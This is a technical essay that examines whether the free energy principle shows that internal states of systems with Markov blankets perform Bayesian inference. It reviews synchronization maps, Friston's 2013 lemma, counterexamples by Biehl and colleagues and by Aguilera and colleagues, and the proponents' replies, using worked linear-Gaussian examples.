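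If the internal state stays close to b, the map between averages is the identity, while the map between most probable states is a step function. Neither gives a good Gaussian belief. At b = 0.2, a narrow Gaussian centred at +1 leaves out a 40% chance that the external state is near −1, and its KL divergence from the posterior is 0.51 nats. An equally narrow Gaussian centred at the average, 0.2, covers values the external state almost never takes, and its divergence is about 32 nats. Yet the expected internal state equals b, so it determines the entire posterior. A two-peaked belief could match that posterior exactly, so the failure here comes from requiring the belief to be Gaussian.

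A jump in the most probable internal state can prevent the synchronization map σ from existing. Suppose that the internal state is a switch, such as a gene that is either on (+1) or off (−1), and that it is on with probability (1 + b)/2. Let the external state be Gaussian with mean b. The most probable internal state is "on" at both b = 0.2 and b = 0.8, but the most probable external states are 0.2 and 0.8, so no function can map one to the other. A map between the averages does exist, because the average internal and external states both equal b. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* notes that using the most probable state can cause problems and that some work uses the average instead.

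The Laplace approximation does not remove the difficulty, because it works from a single peak. If there are several, someone has to choose one, and different choices can give different maps.

Friston and colleagues address the case where no single state is most probable. They reply that well-behaved distributions are "generally guaranteed" if one describes a system in generalised coordinates, which include its position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives. Their distribution over these coordinates is Gaussian because they treat the noise as smooth and approximate the drift as linear over a short interval. This is reasonable for a system that stays near one peak of its probability density during that interval. It seems to help less when, given the blanket state, the external states could be near either of two peaks, because a linear approximation around one peak leaves out the other.

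In 2019 Friston argued that a smooth map is "assured" because every blanket state has a unique pair of most probable states, one internal and one external. The two-peaked example shows that the pair need not be unique. Even when it is, the map may not exist, because uniqueness makes each member of the pair a function of the blanket state, but not necessarily of the other member. In the four-variable system, the blanket states (0, 1) and (0, −1) each have a unique pair, but the two pairs have the same internal member and different external ones.

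Even if σ exists, it may not be smooth. Suppose that, given a blanket state b, the most probable internal state is b³ and the most probable external state is b. Both vary smoothly with b, and no two blanket states have the same most probable internal state, so σ exists. It is the cube root, whose slope becomes infinite at zero. Friston's equation for the descent on free energy relies on the slope of σ, so *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* lists a smooth σ with an invertible slope among the assumptions the argument needs. Ramstead and colleagues, who defend the principle, say only that a synchronization map "usually" exists.

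## Whether the belief belongs to the actual internal state or to an average

Even where a synchronization map exists, it pairs average internal states with average external states, and a cell is hardly ever in its average state. Two bacteria can have membranes in exactly the same state but different enzyme levels. They can disagree about the sugar outside if beliefs belong to actual internal states, but they must agree if beliefs belong to the average internal state for a given membrane state, because that average is the same for both. Proponents of the free-energy principle first attributed beliefs to actual internal states and have since attributed them to averages.

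### The lemma of 2013

Friston's *Life as we know it* starts with the drift of the internal states, which depends only on the blanket and the internal states themselves. At steady state, however, this drift also follows a winding path towards probable states of the whole system, including the external states. Internal and active states therefore behave "as if they know where they are in the space of external states".

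His solution is to average over the outside. For any given blanket and internal states, the drift is the same whatever the external state happens to be, so it equals its own average under the posterior. Once averaged, it depends only on how probable the blanket and internal states are. Friston then introduces the encoded belief, q(η | μ), as an "arbitrary" distribution over external states that the internal state picks out. His free energy lemma asserts that there is a free energy whose slopes give the motion of the internal and active states:

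drift of (a, μ) = −(Γ + Q)∇F(s, a, μ)

Here F is variational free energy, surprisal plus divergence, as before.

The short proof starts from the fact that the drift already descends surprisal. Free energy is surprisal plus a divergence, so for the drift to descend free energy in the same way, the divergence must have a slope of zero. Friston reasons that the divergence must then be at its minimum, and that the encoded belief must therefore equal the posterior. He concludes that the internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

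In this argument, μ stands for the internal state the system is actually in, and the only averaging is over external states.

### Six steps and where they fail

Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai posted a critique of this argument in early 2020 and published a revised version the following year. Biehl and colleagues reconstruct the argument in six steps:

1. Write the drift of the whole system in terms of the slope of log p.
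2. Write the drift of the internal and active states in terms of their own slopes alone, using only the probabilities of blanket and internal states.
3. Assert the free energy lemma: for some belief q(η | μ), the same drift is a descent on free energy.
4. Infer that the divergence of q from the posterior has a slope of zero in the directions of the internal and active states.
5. Infer that q equals the posterior.
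6. Interpret q as a belief that the internal states encode, and its equality with the posterior as Bayesian inference.

They have reservations about the first two steps, because the formula in step 1 assumes Gaussian noise without memory and step 2 leaves out any circulation that links one group of states to another. But they also show by counterexample that steps 3 and 5 can both fail, and the interpretation in step 6 depends mainly on those two steps.

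Their simplest counterexample to the lemma has one variable of each kind. The active variable a affects the external variable η, whose drift is −η + a/2, and the other three variables each drift back to zero without affecting one another. The system has a genuine Markov blanket. The posterior mean is a/4, so the posterior is centred on 1 when a is 4 and on −1 when a is −4. The encoded belief depends only on μ, which is independent of a, so it cannot change with the posterior. Whatever q is chosen, the distance between the belief and the posterior therefore changes with a, and its slope is not zero.

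Biehl and colleagues also derive a requirement that applies beyond the case of an internal variable that interacts with nothing. In linear systems of the kind the original lemma covers, the lemma can hold only if the active states provide no information about the external states beyond what the sensory states already provide. This is awkward for a theory of action, because how a bacterium has been swimming normally provides information about where it is. Restoring the circulation that step 2 left out does not make the lemma hold in general. In one of their examples, the mean of the encoded belief would have to fall as the internal state rises to match the motion of the active states, but rise to match the motion of the internal states.

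The inference in step 5 fails for a different reason. A slope of zero at one point may indicate a minimum, but the lemma requires a slope of zero at every internal state. Such a function is flat, so no point is lower than any other. Even a true minimum of the divergence may not be zero, since the available beliefs may not include the posterior.

To show how bad this can get, they use a chain in which the external variable interacts with the sensory one, the sensory with the active and the active with the internal. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean s/2 and variance 1. Now assign the same belief to every internal state, a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. The divergence is

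KL = ½ (m − s/2)²

This does not change with the active or internal state, so its slopes are zero and the lemma holds exactly. But if m is 10 and s is 0, the belief is 50 nats from the posterior, and the gap grows without limit as m increases.

They do not draw the further conclusion that, in this chain, the lemma is exactly true only if the internal state has no effect on the estimate it supposedly encodes. If the mean of the belief did change with the internal state, as it should when the internal state encodes an estimate, the slope of the divergence would contain the term m′(μ)(m(μ) − s/2), where m′ is the rate at which the mean changes. This term varies with s, so it cannot cancel for every sensory state unless m′ is zero.

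Biehl and colleagues point out that the lemma would be trivially true if q could depend on the blanket as well as on the internal state. A theorist could then define q as the posterior given the blanket. Because that posterior is the same whatever the internal state is, q would not depend on the internal state at all.

### The move to expected states

Later versions of the theory come close to making that change. Two 2019 papers, one by Friston and one by Parr and colleagues, attach the belief to the most probable internal state given the blanket, which in a Gaussian system is the expected internal state, μ(b). Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues still define the pairing through most probable states in their 2025 review. The difference from the 2013 version is easy to miss because Friston uses the same letter for the actual state and the most probable one, setting the latter in bold.

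Biehl and colleagues call the new version "a considerable departure" from the old one and say that their counterexamples to steps 3 and 5 do not apply to it. But they see another problem with it, because the most probable internal state is a function of the blanket alone.

Biehl and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A photocopy of a photocopy cannot contain more information about the original letter than the first photocopy does. Here the blanket corresponds to the first photocopy. Once the blanket is known, the actual internal state and μ(b) are independent, so the actual internal state can contain no more information about μ(b) than the blanket does. The blanket determines μ(b) completely. They conclude that if μ(b) is what encodes the belief, it is unclear how far the internal states, rather than the sensory and active states, encode it.

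A biologist who already knew a bacterium's long-run statistics would need to examine only its membrane to find out what it "believes" at this moment. Her answer would be the same whatever the state of the chemistry inside.

A further, less damaging objection is that, given a Markov blanket, the internal states cannot predict the external ones better than the blanket does. A weather forecaster who relies entirely on instruments cannot know more about today's weather than the readings contain, but the belief is still hers. In most inference, some information is lost before it reaches whoever is inferring. It would be strange, though, to attribute a forecast to her if her own state of mind made no difference to it. In the later version, the actual internal state likewise makes no difference to the attributed belief.

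### What the actual state is worth

A defender might answer that the actual state is usually close enough to the expected one that the distinction doesn't matter. None of these papers quantifies the difference, but the covariances in the three-variable example are enough to calculate it.

In that example σ(μ) = μ, so reading the actual internal state through the synchronization map means using it directly as the prediction of the external state. The mean squared error is then the variance of η − μ:

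¾ + ¾ − 2 × ¼ = 1

Always guessing the mean, 0, would give an error of only 0.75, and predicting −b/2 from the blanket would give an error of 0.5.

The same thing happens with whole beliefs. The actual internal state encodes a Gaussian with mean μ and variance ½, and its divergence from the posterior is (μ + b/2)². The average divergence equals the variance of the internal state around its expected value, which is 0.5 nats. The prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ¾, is on average about 0.30 nats from the posterior. The system would therefore be closer to the posterior, on average, if it always encoded the prior.

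The two versions of the theory take the average at different steps. Averaging the internal states first gives a belief with a divergence of 0. Calculating the divergence for each actual internal state's belief and then averaging gives 0.5. The belief of the average state can therefore be accurate even when the beliefs of the actual states are not.

None of this means that the actual state is uninformative. The trouble is that σ treats every random wobble of the internal state as news about the outside. An observer who allowed for the noise would divide the internal state by three before using it, and would then do better than guesswork:

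| Source of the belief | Mean squared error | Average KL divergence from the posterior, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Actual internal state, through σ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Prior, never changing | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Actual internal state, divided by 3 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Expected internal state, through σ | 0.50 | 0 |

The belief in the third row has a variance of ⅔, which reflects the extra uncertainty. It is the best belief about the outside given only the internal state, but the synchronization map does not assign it.

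How much this matters depends on how noisy the inside is. Here is a system with a much quieter one:

| Π | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 51.5 | 100 |
| μ | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The outside and the blanket have the same statistics as before. The expected internal state is still −b/2, so the synchronization map and the posterior are unchanged. But the variance of the internal state around its expected value has fallen from ½ to 1/200. Applying σ to the actual internal state now gives an error of 0.505 and an average divergence of 0.005 nats, almost as good as estimating from the blanket itself. The internal state now has about 98% of the blanket's information about the outside, compared with about 29% in the noisy system.

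More generally, if the internal state has variance v around its expected value, the squared error in this family of systems is 0.5 + v and the average divergence is v. By squared error, the map does better than guessing only when v is below ¼. The error has no upper limit because v has none. All these systems share one synchronization map, so we could not tell from finding that map in an organism whether its actual states were accurate or useless.

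An average of internal variables can have little noise even when each variable is noisy. If a hundred internal variables are each as noisy as the original one, and their noise is independent once the blanket is fixed, their average behaves exactly like the internal variable in the second matrix. A brain could therefore get a reliable estimate by pooling unreliable neurons, and a cell could do the same with molecules. Pooling works less well if the noise is correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between the deviations of any two variables, the variance of the average cannot fall below 0.05, however many variables there are. Something in the system also has to respond to the average rather than to single variables.

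The noise in the internal state could also be defended as a way of sampling from the posterior, but a Markov blanket doesn't ensure that the noise matches the uncertainty about the outside. In the original example, the two do match. The internal state is scattered around −b/2 with a variance of ½, the same as the posterior's, so it behaves like a random draw from the posterior. Some neuroscientists think brains represent uncertainty this way, by letting activity wander among the possible interpretations of a scene. On that reading, an error of 1 is not a failure, because random draws from the posterior would produce the same error. But the variances match because the example is symmetric. The quiet system has the same posterior and a hundredth of the internal variance.

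### The reply

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) took the criticism in good humour, writing that "No one likes to be told that they have made mistakes". They judged some of the observations correct but concluded that none of them confounds the principle.

They agree that the 2013 paper left conditions unstated. They explain that the principle applies only to Markov blankets that arise from sparse couplings, where no state is directly influenced by all the others. Their current version also requires active states to be conditionally independent of external states, and sensory states to be conditionally independent of internal states. It rules out circulation between external and sensory states on one side and active and internal states on the other. These conditions exclude the counterexample in which the active variable pushes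 the external one.

The chain meets every condition in the reply, because each variable interacts only with its neighbours and there is no circulation. The lemma still holds for the chain, but the encoded belief is 50 nats from the posterior.

The conditions can also prevent sensory states from influencing internal states directly. Biehl and colleagues show that if circulation links neither internal nor external states to the blanket, sensory states can influence internal states only through active states. They doubt that "sensory" is the right word in that case. Friston and colleagues treat this arrangement as a special case that may be common in cells, where actin filaments lie between the membrane and the interior. In their general formulation, circulation between active and internal states allows sensory states to influence internal states directly.

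They treat the divergence between belief and posterior differently, arguing that its size does not matter. If the divergence is the same everywhere along the line of expected internal states, free energy and surprisal have the same slopes along that line, so a system that descends one also descends the other. But they say nothing guarantees that the divergence is constant, so they claim that such systems can always be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

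This is a fair point about motion, but it leaves out much of what people mean by inference. Suppose we add 10 to the mean of every encoded belief in the three-variable example. The expected internal state for b = 1 then encodes an estimate of 9.5 where the evidence supports −0.5. The divergence is 100 nats for every blanket state, and because it is constant, the system passes. Friston and colleagues note that people who use these methods try to keep the divergence small, but they call this "a purely practical consideration". That may be true for a statistician building a model, but if the question is whether a bacterium has inferred that there is sugar nearby, a belief that is always wrong by the same amount is a poor candidate for an inference.

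The reply states that the states that encode beliefs "are not the internal states at any given moment", and that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. An earlier version, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020), faulted the critics for overlooking this. The published version adds that the 2013 paper also failed to specify it. Calling this an omission seems generous, since the 2013 lemma describes the drift at the actual internal state and attaches the belief to that state. Biehl and colleagues more accurately call the later theory a different proposal.

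Friston and colleagues defend the use of averages as ordinary scientific practice. They give the example of the evoked response, which neuroscientists obtain by averaging recordings over many presentations of a stimulus such as a flash of light. They suggest that if researchers can study perception through averages, it is unremarkable for a theory to describe it that way too.

The comparison shows that expected internal states are legitimate objects of study, but not that they are the animal's beliefs. Researchers average on a computer after the experiment, whereas the animal has to react to each flash as it comes. Kirchhoff's spike-train example raised the same difficulty, since no neuron receives an average over trials. Reducing the variance of the original internal variable from ½ to 1/200 would take a hundred repetitions of the same blanket state, and a bacterium cannot wait for those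 before it turns. Pooling a hundred molecules would achieve the same reduction at once, but then the estimate would be in the bacterium's actual state, and the argument would not need averages over occasions.

Evoked responses are not quite the right averages either, because experimenters usually average over repetitions of an external stimulus, while the theory requires an average over occasions with the same blanket state. The same flash of light can affect the receptors differently each time, so an evoked response may combine the expected internal states for many blanket states.

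The published reply also adds the example of a mercury thermometer. The temperature of the room is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the mercury's volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Friston and colleagues say we can regard the thermometer as a physical system responding to forces or as a device inferring the temperature of the room.

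The thermometer example is persuasive partly because the height of the column hardly varies once the volume of the mercury is fixed, so a single reading is enough. If the column instead jumped up and down at random by twenty degrees, its average height at each temperature, and hence its synchronization map, could be the same as before. But few people would then say that its present height was a belief about the room.

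The main text of the reply does not discuss the data-processing argument, but it confirms the premise the argument depends on, that beliefs belong to expected internal states.

### Quiet systems and ensembles

Proponents can still attribute the belief to the actual internal state by assuming that the noise is small. Friston did so in a 2019 footnote, supposing "for the moment" that σ gives nearly the same result for the actual internal state as for the most probable one, so that every internal state encodes a belief. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues discuss "precise particles", things whose internal and blanket states move without random fluctuations. They explain that the internal state of such a thing always coincides with its most probable value, and Da Costa repeats the explanation in his thesis.

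Delay, as well as noise, can make the internal state differ from its most probable value given the current blanket state. If the blanket changes quickly and the inside responds slowly, the internal state will lag behind that value even if nothing inside is random. The two coincide in general only if the most probable value takes account of the blanket's history.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) attaches beliefs to internal "paths of least action", the courses that internal states would most probably take. According to the paper, such a path can describe either a single thing in which random fluctuations are negligible or the average behaviour of an ensemble. The two cases share the same mathematics but differ in what holds the belief. If fluctuations are negligible, an individual bacterium can have a belief about the sugar now. If the path is an average, the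 belief belongs to a statistical summary of many bacteria, or of one bacterium on many occasions, and any particular bacterium may be in a state that encodes something quite different.

Da Costa and colleagues take a position in between. They assign a belief to every internal state, but only the expected internal state encodes the posterior. An individual system can therefore have a belief and be wrong, which is closer to how we ordinarily talk about beliefs. How wrong its beliefs are depends on the system's noise.

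The calculation above suggests how to ask that question of a real organism. Reading its actual internal state through σ gives a smaller squared error than guesswork only if the noise in that state, once σ has translated it into external units, has a smaller variance than the expected external state. Large systems have an advantage because they have more parts to pool, and Friston expects internal states to matter only at scales large enough to suppress random fluctuations. Small systems may be too noisy, since some proteins in a bacterium exist in only a handful of copies. Neither a Markov blanket nor a synchronization map establishes whether the noise is small enough, so someone would have to measure it in each case.

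## Whether internal states update beliefs over time

To track a changing world, a belief has to reflect earlier evidence as well as the latest. For the bacterium that drifts between sugar-rich and sugar-poor water, one occupied receptor raised the probability of rich water from 25% to 75%. Suppose the bacterium takes two readings before the water changes. If the receptor is occupied both times, Bayes' rule gives 96%. If it is empty the first time and occupied the second, the readings cancel and the probability returns to 25%. A Bayesian filter is a procedure that carries an estimate forward and corrects it with each new reading.

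The synchronization map σ assigns the same belief to the expected internal state for both of these histories, because that state depends only on the present blanket state. A belief based on the present receptor alone is 75% in both cases.

The actual internal state may retain information about past blanket states, but this does not help estimate the external state. In the three-variable example without circulation, the internal state's drift is −(μ + b/2), so it follows a fading average of past blanket states. Because of the Markov blanket, however, the internal state adds no information about the external state once the present blanket state is known.

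In this example, the past does contain useful information. An ideal filter given a long history of the blanket and internal variables would estimate the external variable with an error variance of 0.47. The present blanket state alone gives 0.50, and adding the present internal state leaves it at 0.50. If some of a cell's molecules do keep a useful record of earlier readings, a defender could count them as part of the blanket, but then the record would be stored in the blanket, and the internal states would still add nothing to the estimate.

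Proponents speak of updating for a different reason, namely that internal states move down the slope of free energy, as the estimate in a variational algorithm does.

### Two rates of change

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley test this claim on linear systems with weak couplings. They separate two quantities that Friston, and Parr and colleagues, had written with the same symbol. One is the rate at which the expected external state changes as the blanket moves:

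dη(b)/dt = Σ_ηb Σ_b⁻¹ db/dt

The other is the marginal flow, the average drift of the external states over all occasions on which the blanket is in state b:

⟨drift of η⟩_b = J_ηη η(b) + J_ηb b

The matrix J describes the drift, so J_ηb measures how strongly the blanket pushes the external states. The first equation contains the blanket's actual movement, which depends on the noise and the values of the other variables, while the second contains only the blanket's present state.

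Friston showed that the marginal flow of a group of states follows the slope of surprisal if no solenoidal flow links the group to the rest, which connects the marginal flow to free energy. The synchronization map, however, connects expected states, so the chain rule applies to the rates at which expected states change. To join these two steps, the argument for inference has to assume that the expected state changes at the rate of the marginal flow.

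In the three-variable example, the marginal flow doesn't equal the average rate of change of the expected external state. When the blanket variable b is 1, the expected external state is −½. The external drift, −(η + b/2), then averages zero, so the marginal flow is zero. But b is falling at an average rate of ½, so the expected external state, −b/2, is rising at an average rate of ¼.

The problem can also be seen in terms of free energy. The expected internal state is where free energy is lowest for the present blanket state, so the slope there is always zero, which Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, calls trivial. If the expected internal state moved down the slope of free energy, according to the 2019 equation, it would never move, but it moves whenever the blanket state does.

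Aguilera and colleagues also derive approximations for weak couplings. With one external and one blanket variable, let c_o be the strength with which the outside affects the blanket (observation) and c_a the strength with which the blanket affects the outside (action). If each variable on its own decays at rate 1, then to first order:

rate of change of the expected external state ≈ −½(c_a + c_o)(b − noise)

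marginal flow ≈ ½(c_a − c_o) b

The noise appears in only one of the two expressions, and the action term has opposite signs in them. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that, at this order, the expressions agree only if there is no noise and c_a is zero, which describes an agent that observes its surroundings without affecting them.

Even this case gives the principle little support. A stable linear system without noise comes to rest, and then there is nothing left to infer. The marginal flow follows the slope of free energy only if there is no solenoidal flow between the groups, which at this order requires c_a and c_o to be equal. An agent that does not act would then not observe either. For weakly coupled systems, both steps of the argument therefore hold, to first order, only when inside and outside are unrelated.

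The simulations used six variables: two internal, two external, one sensory and one active. Aguilera and colleagues set the couplings at random to +0.1 or −0.1 and compared the true expected external state with a variable that moved at the rate of the marginal flow. The first system had noise of 0.1 and symmetric interactions between the groups. The second was meant to be as favourable as possible, with noise of only 0.001 and a blanket that did not influence the external variables. In both systems, the variable driven by the marginal flow behaved like a random walk, while the true expected state did not.

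This is a demanding test, because a variable that accumulates small errors without correcting them will drift even if its rate is nearly right. The result counts against the claim that the marginal flow reproduces the path of the expected state, but it does not show whether the flow at least points in the right direction.

### A spiral that the marginal flow misses

The direction can be wrong too, as Aguilera and colleagues show with one external and one blanket variable:

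dη/dt = −η + 1.2b + noise

db/dt = −η − b + noise

Without the noise, this system spirals into the point where both variables are zero. The blanket pushes the external variable up, the external variable pushes the blanket down, and each also decays on its own.

At steady state the two variables are almost uncorrelated, so the expected external state for b = 1 is only about 0.05. The average push on the external variable is then +1.15, away from zero. Aguilera and colleagues point out that someone relying on the marginal flow would conclude that the expected external state moves away from zero, even though the system is heading toward zero. The marginal flow is calculated with the blanket fixed at 1, but the blanket is falling at an average rate of 1.05, and the push on the external variable reverses once the blanket has fallen far enough.

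| System, with b = 1 | Expected external state | Marginal flow | Average rate of change of the expected external state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable example | −0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Spiral | +0.05 | +1.15 | −0.05 |

The spiral has no internal variable, so by itself it isn't evidence about inference. It also has solenoidal flow between the outside and the blanket, which the 2019 argument ruled out. But later versions of the principle allow such flow between external and sensory states, so if the blanket variable is a sensory one, a defender can't exclude the example on that ground.

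### Inference only on average

In their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr offered a weaker reading, in which internal states can be interpreted as performing inference only on average. This reading requires only that the marginal flow point down the slope of free energy, not that the expected state follow that slope.

Aguilera and colleagues have two objections to this. The first is that the synchronization map can no longer be used for its original purpose. Its slope converts the rate of change of the expected internal state into that of the expected external state, but it does not convert one marginal flow into the other. Converting the flows requires a new map, which they derive for linear systems when the relevant matrices are invertible. Other systems may have no unique map. They think this problem can be solved.

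Their second, more serious objection is that even with the new map, no variable in the system has to move down the free energy gradient. They compare the weaker reading to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what an individual organism will do, since that depends on the organism's own history. They add that this makes the principle hard to combine with enactivism, in which history is central.

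The problem is mainly which moments the marginal flow averages together. If a researcher starts a thousand copies of the spiral in the same state and averages their paths, the noise cancels and the average spirals into zero, which is an accurate picture of the system. The marginal flow instead averages over all the moments at which the blanket is at 1, whatever came before them. The external variable is high at some of these moments and low at others, and the blanket is about to move differently in each case. An average over repetitions of the same history would support a claim about updating, but the marginal flow discards the history that a filter would use.

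### The replies

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the results and agree that the average of a flow is not in general the flow of the average. They trace the confusion to an "unfortunate notational choice" by Parr and colleagues. In their view, the principle never assumed that the two were equal, so the critique shows how not to read the principle. They propose putting averaging brackets around the left-hand side of the equation for the external flow.

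The corrected equation holds if the brackets stand for the marginal flow, but the chain rule then cannot be applied, which is the gap Aguilera and colleagues had identified. If the brackets stand for the average rate at which the expected state itself changes, the equation still fails, because in the three-variable example that rate is ¼ and the right-hand side is zero.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also object that two flows can share a resting point without resembling each other. They take a flow that runs straight to the origin from every direction and rotate each of its arrows by a quarter-turn, which produces a flow that circles the origin forever. They argue from this that we should not expect the slope of free energy to describe the motion of external states. The argument is good, but it applies equally to internal states. Even if free energy and surprisal have the same minimum, it does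 not follow that anything moves towards it as a learner would. They seem to accept this, since they add that the principle does not address "whether systems actually do really minimise free energy gradients".

Heins gives a more constructive reply. He agrees about the marginal flow but looks at the actual internal and blanket states instead of the expected ones. His example has the same precision matrix as the three-variable example, with noise four times as strong. He holds the external variable at each of many values and asks where the internal and blanket variables would settle. The resting points form a line. If there is no solenoidal flow between the external and blanket variables, the internal state on this line equals its expected value given the blanket state, and free energy is lowest there. This remains true however strong the solenoidal flow between the blanket and internal variables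 is. But when that flow is present, adding solenoidal flow between the external and blanket variables rotates the resting points away from the line of lowest free energy. It also draws them closer together, which Heins connects with faster convergence.

In the simplest case, without circulation, the actual internal state always drifts downhill in free energy, at a rate of one quarter of the slope. For example, when the blanket state is 1, the slope is 4 and the drift is −1 at μ = 0.5, while at μ = 0 the slope is 2 and the drift is −½. An internal state that encodes the wrong belief for the present blanket state therefore tends to move toward one that encodes the right belief.

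This is the best case for updating in the state-based version of the theory, and it supports more than the marginal flow did. But the internal state still approaches the belief that fits the present blanket state, and its memory of earlier blanket states only slows that approach, whereas a filter would use the same memory to improve its estimate.

Aguilera and colleagues found that, in weakly coupled systems, removing solenoidal flow between the groups of states requires symmetric interactions, so that the agent affects its surroundings exactly as they affect it. Few organisms meet this condition. The sun, for example, warms a lizard's skin without being affected by it. In another commentary, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) derive the conditions under which, in Gaussian steady states, a lack of direct influence between inside and outside yields a Markov blanket.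 If solenoidal flow may link external with sensory states, and active with internal states, but not across these two pairs, a blanket exists if and only if the product of two matrices is zero. One matrix describes the solenoidal flow between external and sensory states, and the other describes the statistical coupling between sensory and internal states.

They argue that this becomes likely in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, because both matrices are then mostly zeros. For nonlinear systems, the argument also requires that the solenoidal flow between two variables not depend on a third. They leave to future work whether realistic models meet this condition. If they are right, blankets may be common even though the small systems of Aguilera and colleagues rarely have one. How common blankets are doesn't bear on the marginal flow, since the three-variable example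 has a perfect blanket and its two rates still differ.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, argues more boldly that the principle reveals little about linear systems because they do nothing interesting. On average they settle at a fixed point, so their internal states can match the most likely external state but have nothing to track. Sakthivadivel adds that a few simulated runs do not represent the average behaviour the principle describes. Ramstead and colleagues repeat the argument and call the systems one-dimensional, although the simulated ones had six variables.

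The argument conflates two meanings of "most likely external state". The most likely external state of a linear system over the long run is fixed. But the synchronization map uses the most likely external state given the blanket, which in the three-variable example is −b/2 and is always changing. Proponents also cannot easily dismiss linear systems, because the exact match between encoded beliefs and posteriors is a result about Gaussian distributions, and linear systems are the standard way to get them. Calling these systems too simple to reveal updating would also make them weak evidence for inference.

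Aguilera and colleagues answered the commentaries on their critique in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023). They now describe several technical theories, which researchers increasingly group under the name "Bayesian mechanics", and say that their critique addressed one of them, the approximate Bayesian inference lemma, which relies on the synchronization map. Apart from the technical review, they consider their paper's main contribution to be showing that both critics and proponents should work with specific models. If there are several theories, the failure of one derivation doesn't refute the others, but its conclusions don't carry over to them either. Proponents of each theory therefore have to show separately that internal states update anything.

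### From states to paths

Ramstead and colleagues sort the theories by what the internal states are said to follow. In mode-matching, the most likely external state does not change, and the most likely internal state corresponds to it. They call this static inference and compare it to a statistician fitting a linear model to data. In mode-tracking, the most likely external state moves and the most likely internal state moves with it. Path-tracking drops the steady state and uses the probabilities of whole trajectories, so that internal and active paths look as if they predict external ones. They consider this the most general version but say it implies nothing about the specific form of the motion.

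Sakthivadivel had conjectured that paths were the remedy. He proposed fixing how the average path changes over time, then choosing the most spread-out distribution over paths consistent with it. The result can be read as a chain of beliefs, one for each moment. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, by Friston and six co-authors, develops a fuller version. It describes a system at each moment by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on, which together give the path around that moment, as the terms of a Taylor series do. A path is more surprising the further its motion departs from the drift, so the least surprising path, called the path of least action, is the one the system would take without noise.

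The Markov blanket now follows directly from which variables influence which. If no variable's drift depends on both internal and external states, and the noises are independent, then the surprisal of a path splits into two parts, one involving external and blanket states and the other involving internal and blanket states. Internal and external paths are therefore independent given the blanket path. This requires neither a steady state nor special values of the couplings.

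However, a blanket for states need not be a blanket for paths. In the three-variable example, the drift of the single blanket variable depends on both neighbours. If that variable rises faster than expected, either neighbour could be responsible, so information about one changes the estimate of the other.

Friston and his co-authors then pair each blanket path with its internal path of least action. If no two blanket paths share an internal path, they can define the encoded belief as the posterior over external paths given the blanket path. This belief depends on history, so two bacteria with different past receptor readings can have different beliefs even if their receptors are now in the same state. Memory inside the cell can also be useful, because a trace of earlier readings can add a good deal of information about the outside to the receptor's present state, although it would add none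 to a complete record of the receptor.

The path version avoids the objection about marginal flow, because an internal path of least action solves the internal equations for one particular blanket history, rather than averaging over many different pasts. It also avoids the objections to solenoidal flow and most of those to the steady state. Di Paolo and colleagues could still object that it requires the drift to stay constant over the period in question. The path version can handle slow change by treating short periods separately, but it doesn't cover an organism that is acquiring new dynamics.

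Working with paths requires other assumptions. The noise must be Gaussian and have derivatives of every order, whereas most of the work on states assumes noise that is independent from one instant to the next. Taken literally, such smoothness means that someone who knew every derivative at one moment could work out the whole path, including its future. For nonlinear systems, the equations are accurate only over short times. Different blanket paths must also have different internal paths. In the nonlinear case, Friston and his co-authors support this assumption by observing that many maps between spaces of paths have this property. This makes it possible that a given organism has the property, but does not show that it does.

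A posterior conditioned on an entire blanket path uses later readings to infer what was happening at any moment in the middle. Statisticians call this smoothing, as opposed to filtering, which uses only the evidence so far. An organism can't smooth as events unfold, because it doesn't have the later readings yet. Using velocities and accelerations at the present moment reduces this problem, since an organism could estimate them from the recent past, but the belief then covers only a short stretch around the present.

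The equation for the internal path of least action looks very much like a filter:

dμ/dt = Dμ − ∇F

Here μ stands for the internal position together with its velocity, acceleration and so on. The operator D makes position change at the rate given by velocity, velocity at the rate given by acceleration, and so on. The second term corrects the result by moving it down the slope of free energy. Friston and his co-authors show that, with a Gaussian approximation, this is a generalised version of the Kalman-Bucy filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

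But on the path of least action, the slope of free energy is zero, so the correction vanishes. In a footnote, the paper describes the longer equation as "tautologically equivalent" to the one without the slope. The correction matters in simulations, because it makes a simulation that starts away from the path converge to it. The proof also defines the encoded belief as the posterior, as Friston's first version did in 2019.

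Even a very simple device can satisfy the definition. Suppose an internal variable lags behind a sensor, changing at a rate equal to the sensor's value minus its own. Adding the variable's value to its rate of change gives the sensor's value, so no two sensor paths produce the same internal path. By definition, the variable then encodes the exact posterior over whatever drives the sensor, however complicated that is. But the variable would follow the same rule if the sensor became ten times noisier, whereas a Kalman-Bucy filter designed for the noisier sensor would give each reading less weight. The variable retains the evidence, and the theorist draws conclusions from it by using a map from internal paths to posteriors.

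A lagging variable can still be a filter. If the external quantity fluctuates around a mean and the sensor adds its own noise, the best possible filter is a lagging variable with the right speed and scale. The path version of the theory does not address whether the speed is right. That is the more informative question about an organism, because a wrong speed makes the state a poor guide to the outside for anything that reads it by a simple, fixed rule. The consistency equation of Virgo and colleagues is stricter here, since it requires every change of state to agree with Bayes' rule.

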